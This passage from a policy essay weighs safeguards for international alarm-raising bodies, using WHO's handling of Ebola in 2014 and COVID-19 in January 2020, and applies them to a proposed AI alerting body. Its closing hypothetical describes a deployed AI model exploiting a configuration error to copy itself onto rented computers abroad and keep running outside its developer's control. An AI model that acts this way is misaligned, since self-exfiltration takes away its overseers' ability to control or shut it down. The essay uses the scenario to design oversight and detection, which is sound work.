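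The head of an AI body would need the power to issue alerts alone, because the body could not assemble a committee in two hours. The drawback is that governments would know whom to pressure, and nobody could do much about a head who stayed silent. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, explain that national courts treat international organisations as immune, that only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, and that the law on failing to use emergency powers has hardly developed.

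One remedy would be to give the head a few hours after a trigger either to raise the alarm or to publish the reasons for not doing so. In June 2014, Chan's advisers could tell her privately that a declaration might look like a hostile act, but that reason would have been very awkward to publish.

### Published votes and forced dissent

Committees can also hide the effects of pressure, especially if their members feel they ought to agree. Heath describes how this worked during H1N1. The committee met only when the Director-General asked, usually to advise on a proposal from her own staff. She circulated her draft statement during the meeting, and members decided by consensus. They do not seem to have conferred between meetings, so a member who disagreed would have had trouble finding allies.

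Heath's remedy is "forced dissent". Before a meeting, each expert would submit a short statement on what WHO should do and why, and perhaps what evidence would change their mind. WHO already sends members its questions in advance, so they would only have to send back answers. WHO could publish the statements immediately or later. Heath prefers this to opening the meetings to the public, because the real discussion might then move somewhere private.

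The procedure makes it harder for a Director-General to steer a committee, or for an expert to change sides quietly after a call from an ambassador, but it doesn't protect against a call that comes before the expert has written anything. It would not have helped in the spring of 2014, when there was no committee. Heath's separate suggestion, to convene committees before anyone knows whether there is an emergency, would have been more useful then.

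The committee's members already disagreed on 23 January 2020, so false consensus was not the problem. But asking them to write down what would change their minds might have saved a few days. If an opponent of a PHEIC had written "spread between people outside China", WHO could have reconvened the committee immediately after confirming such a case.

Publishing names and votes exposes experts to retaliation. WHO defended its secrecy over H1N1 partly by arguing that companies or governments might lobby the members. The danger would be worse for AI, where an expert who votes for an alarm may be voting against a future employer. An AI body could delay publication by, for example, a year, which would protect members during the crisis but do less to deter them from giving in to pressure. States have accepted more openness about who sits on a WHO committee and what evidence it sees, but they have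 not required WHO to publish individual votes.

### Publishing without the host state's consent

If an alerting body has the right to publish, the host state cannot legally suppress its warnings. The Independent Panel wanted WHO to have explicit authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without any government's approval. It also wanted WHO's experts to have access to outbreaks at short notice.

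States refused the second and gave WHO a weaker form of the first, which Clark and Johnson Sirleaf describe as less unequivocal than the Panel had recommended.

In 2014, WHO published figures that contradicted Guinea's and then worried about how Guinea had taken it, so lack of permission was not the main problem. A clearer right to publish might have helped more in January 2020, when WHO's staff were complaining privately about how little China told them. They could have used it to tell other governments that the data were missing, though not to publish the genome, which WHO did not have.

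Access might have produced more information. WHO's team learned about a cluster of infected hospital staff when it visited Wuhan, and an earlier visit might have revealed the cluster sooner. The team would still have depended on local officials to let it in and provide records.

The usual objection to publication is that governments will tell WHO less if they expect it to make public what they say. Ge's study of outbreak bulletins suggests that publication can also discourage concealment, since isolated countries have less reason to hide an outbreak that WHO will announce anyway. AI adds another risk, because a detailed warning about how a model broke into a hospital's computers might show criminals how to do the same. The body would therefore need to be able to announce a danger without describing the method.

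### A single term and secure income

The Independent Panel proposed limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the idea seemed partly designed to relieve the political pressure on the office. The Panel also wanted states' compulsory dues to cover two-thirds of WHO's basic budget, with no conditions on how WHO spent the rest.

The WHO record gives mixed support for limiting the head of an alerting body to a single term. Brundtland confronted China over SARS after announcing that she would not stand again. But Chan could not be re-elected in 2014 either, and she still waited to declare Ebola an emergency. Tedros was in his first term in January 2020. A single term might have made him bolder by removing the need for votes, but WHO mainly wanted data from China that month.

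Secure income also would not have changed much about either alarm, because Guinea could not threaten WHO's budget and China paid a small part of it. More money would have let WHO send more people to West Africa, which is a good reason to provide it, but a separate one from protecting WHO against political pressure.

These protections would matter more for an AI body, because the states likely to host it would also be likely to be its largest contributors. A fixed term would give the head little protection if states could end it early, as they did with Bustani at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He would have kept his post if removal had required a majority of all the states taking part, including those that abstained. The drawback of so much protection is that states would be stuck for seven years with a head who turned out to be reckless or incompetent.

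States have shown little interest in giving up this leverage. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf report "no reactions" to the proposal for a single term. States set a target for dues to cover half the basic budget instead of the proposed two-thirds, and in 2024 dues still covered only 23%. Donors' reluctance to give without conditions was partly about control, but some doubted that WHO could manage the money well.

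### A second body with its own alarm

If two organisations can raise an alarm, a government that wants to suppress it has to silence both. Africa has had this arrangement since 2022, when the African Union gave its health agency, Africa CDC, the power to declare a continental emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) describes how Africa CDC first used this power, over mpox in August 2024. WHO had ended its own mpox emergency the year before, although the virus was still spreading in Africa. By August 2024, 13 African countries had reported 17,541 cases and 517 deaths, and cases were up 160% on the same period of 2023.

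WHO declared a new PHEIC shortly afterwards. Evaborhene says it is unclear whether Africa CDC influenced the decision, and the same case counts could have persuaded both. The African declaration brought in some help, including $10.4 million from the African Union, but the continent still depended on foreign manufacturers for vaccines.

A second body might have made a difference in June 2014, because an independent African agency could have made the declaration that WHO's senior staff in Africa wanted. However, Africa CDC must consult the affected states before it declares an emergency, and Guinea would have objected to an African declaration as much as to a global one. In January 2020 a second body would have helped only if China had little influence over it, which might have been true of a European agency but probably not of an Asian one.

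Zhang and Guo warn that regional levels of alarm within WHO could split the world's response. Separate organisations could do the same, by contradicting each other in public or by each waiting for the other to go first. A second AI alerting body would also need its own access to models or to the computers they run on, because two bodies that rely on the same company's report amount to one source.

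### What states have accepted

| Safeguard | Effect on Ebola, 2014 | Effect on 23 January 2020 | States' response for WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger (three countries) | PHEIC about ten weeks earlier | PHEIC by 17 January | Accepted for notification, not for declarations |
| Lower level of alarm | Probably an earlier, milder alert | Probably a milder alert that day | Refused, but added a higher level |
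| Head may declare alone | None | None | Accepted in 2005 |
| Forced dissent | None, as no committee met before August | Perhaps an earlier second meeting | Accepted openness about members and evidence only |
| Publishing without consent | Little | Perhaps blunter warnings, with the same gaps in the data | Accepted in a weaker form, without a right of entry |
| Single term | None | Possible but doubtful | No reaction |
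| Secure income | Little on the alarm, more on the response | Little | Agreed to a lower target |
| Second body | Possibly a declaration in June | Possible if China had little hold over it | African states created one in 2022 |

States have mostly been willing to give WHO powers but not to oblige it to use them. They have not adopted a fixed trigger for the declaration, the safeguard that performs best when tested against both cases. Switzer and Eccleston-Turner (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, predicted that the 2024 amendments would probably make no visible difference in the next emergency unless states also changed how they paid for preparedness. When that emergency came in May 2026, WHO acted fast, but under a paragraph that the amendments had barely changed.

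### A hypothetical incident

Suppose the United States and China have nevertheless accepted all these safeguards for an AI body. A model that an American company sells worldwide then exploits a configuration error and copies itself onto rented computers in Chile and Singapore, where it keeps running. It has not deceived or hurt anyone.

Existing rules would not produce an alarm for days, if at all. California's law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and then usually allows 15 days to report it. The European code would allow five days to report a breach like this. Under the proposed triggers, the model's evasion of its developer's control would be enough to call for an international response.

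The company's engineers notice after three hours, and its lawyers start to discuss what to say. After eight hours a technician in Chile sends the AI body a report of strange activity on a rented machine. The body asks the US government about it. Four hours later the government replies that the model has not evaded anyone's control, because the company can shut the copies down whenever it likes, and that raising an alarm over a software fault would do great damage.

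The alarm would stall here because the trigger was supposed to replace judgement with a fact, but only the company can check that fact. The head of the body can declare alone and has a secure job and budget, but has only one technician's word against a government's. The committee's written opinions will differ for the same reason. The body is allowed to publish what it knows, but it knows little.

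Putting the burden of proof on the company would help. The body could treat the copies as out of control until the company showed otherwise, send a lower alert to network operators at once, and raise the full alarm after another 12 hours without proof. *Designing escalation criteria* similarly recommends giving an incident a provisionally high severity until somebody rules out irreversible harm. If Washington is telling the truth, the company can prove it by shutting the copies down. But a rival government could plant a false report and make an American company disprove it in public.

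A second source would be better still, and Singapore could be one, because it does not need American permission to inspect a computer on its territory. If its experts found the model running there and saw the company fail to stop it, the body could raise the alarm that afternoon, whatever the US government said. But this works only because the model left the United States. If it had escaped its restrictions but stayed on the company's machines, no foreign inspector could have examined it, and the body would have had to wait for the company to report it or for an employee to break a confidentiality agreement.
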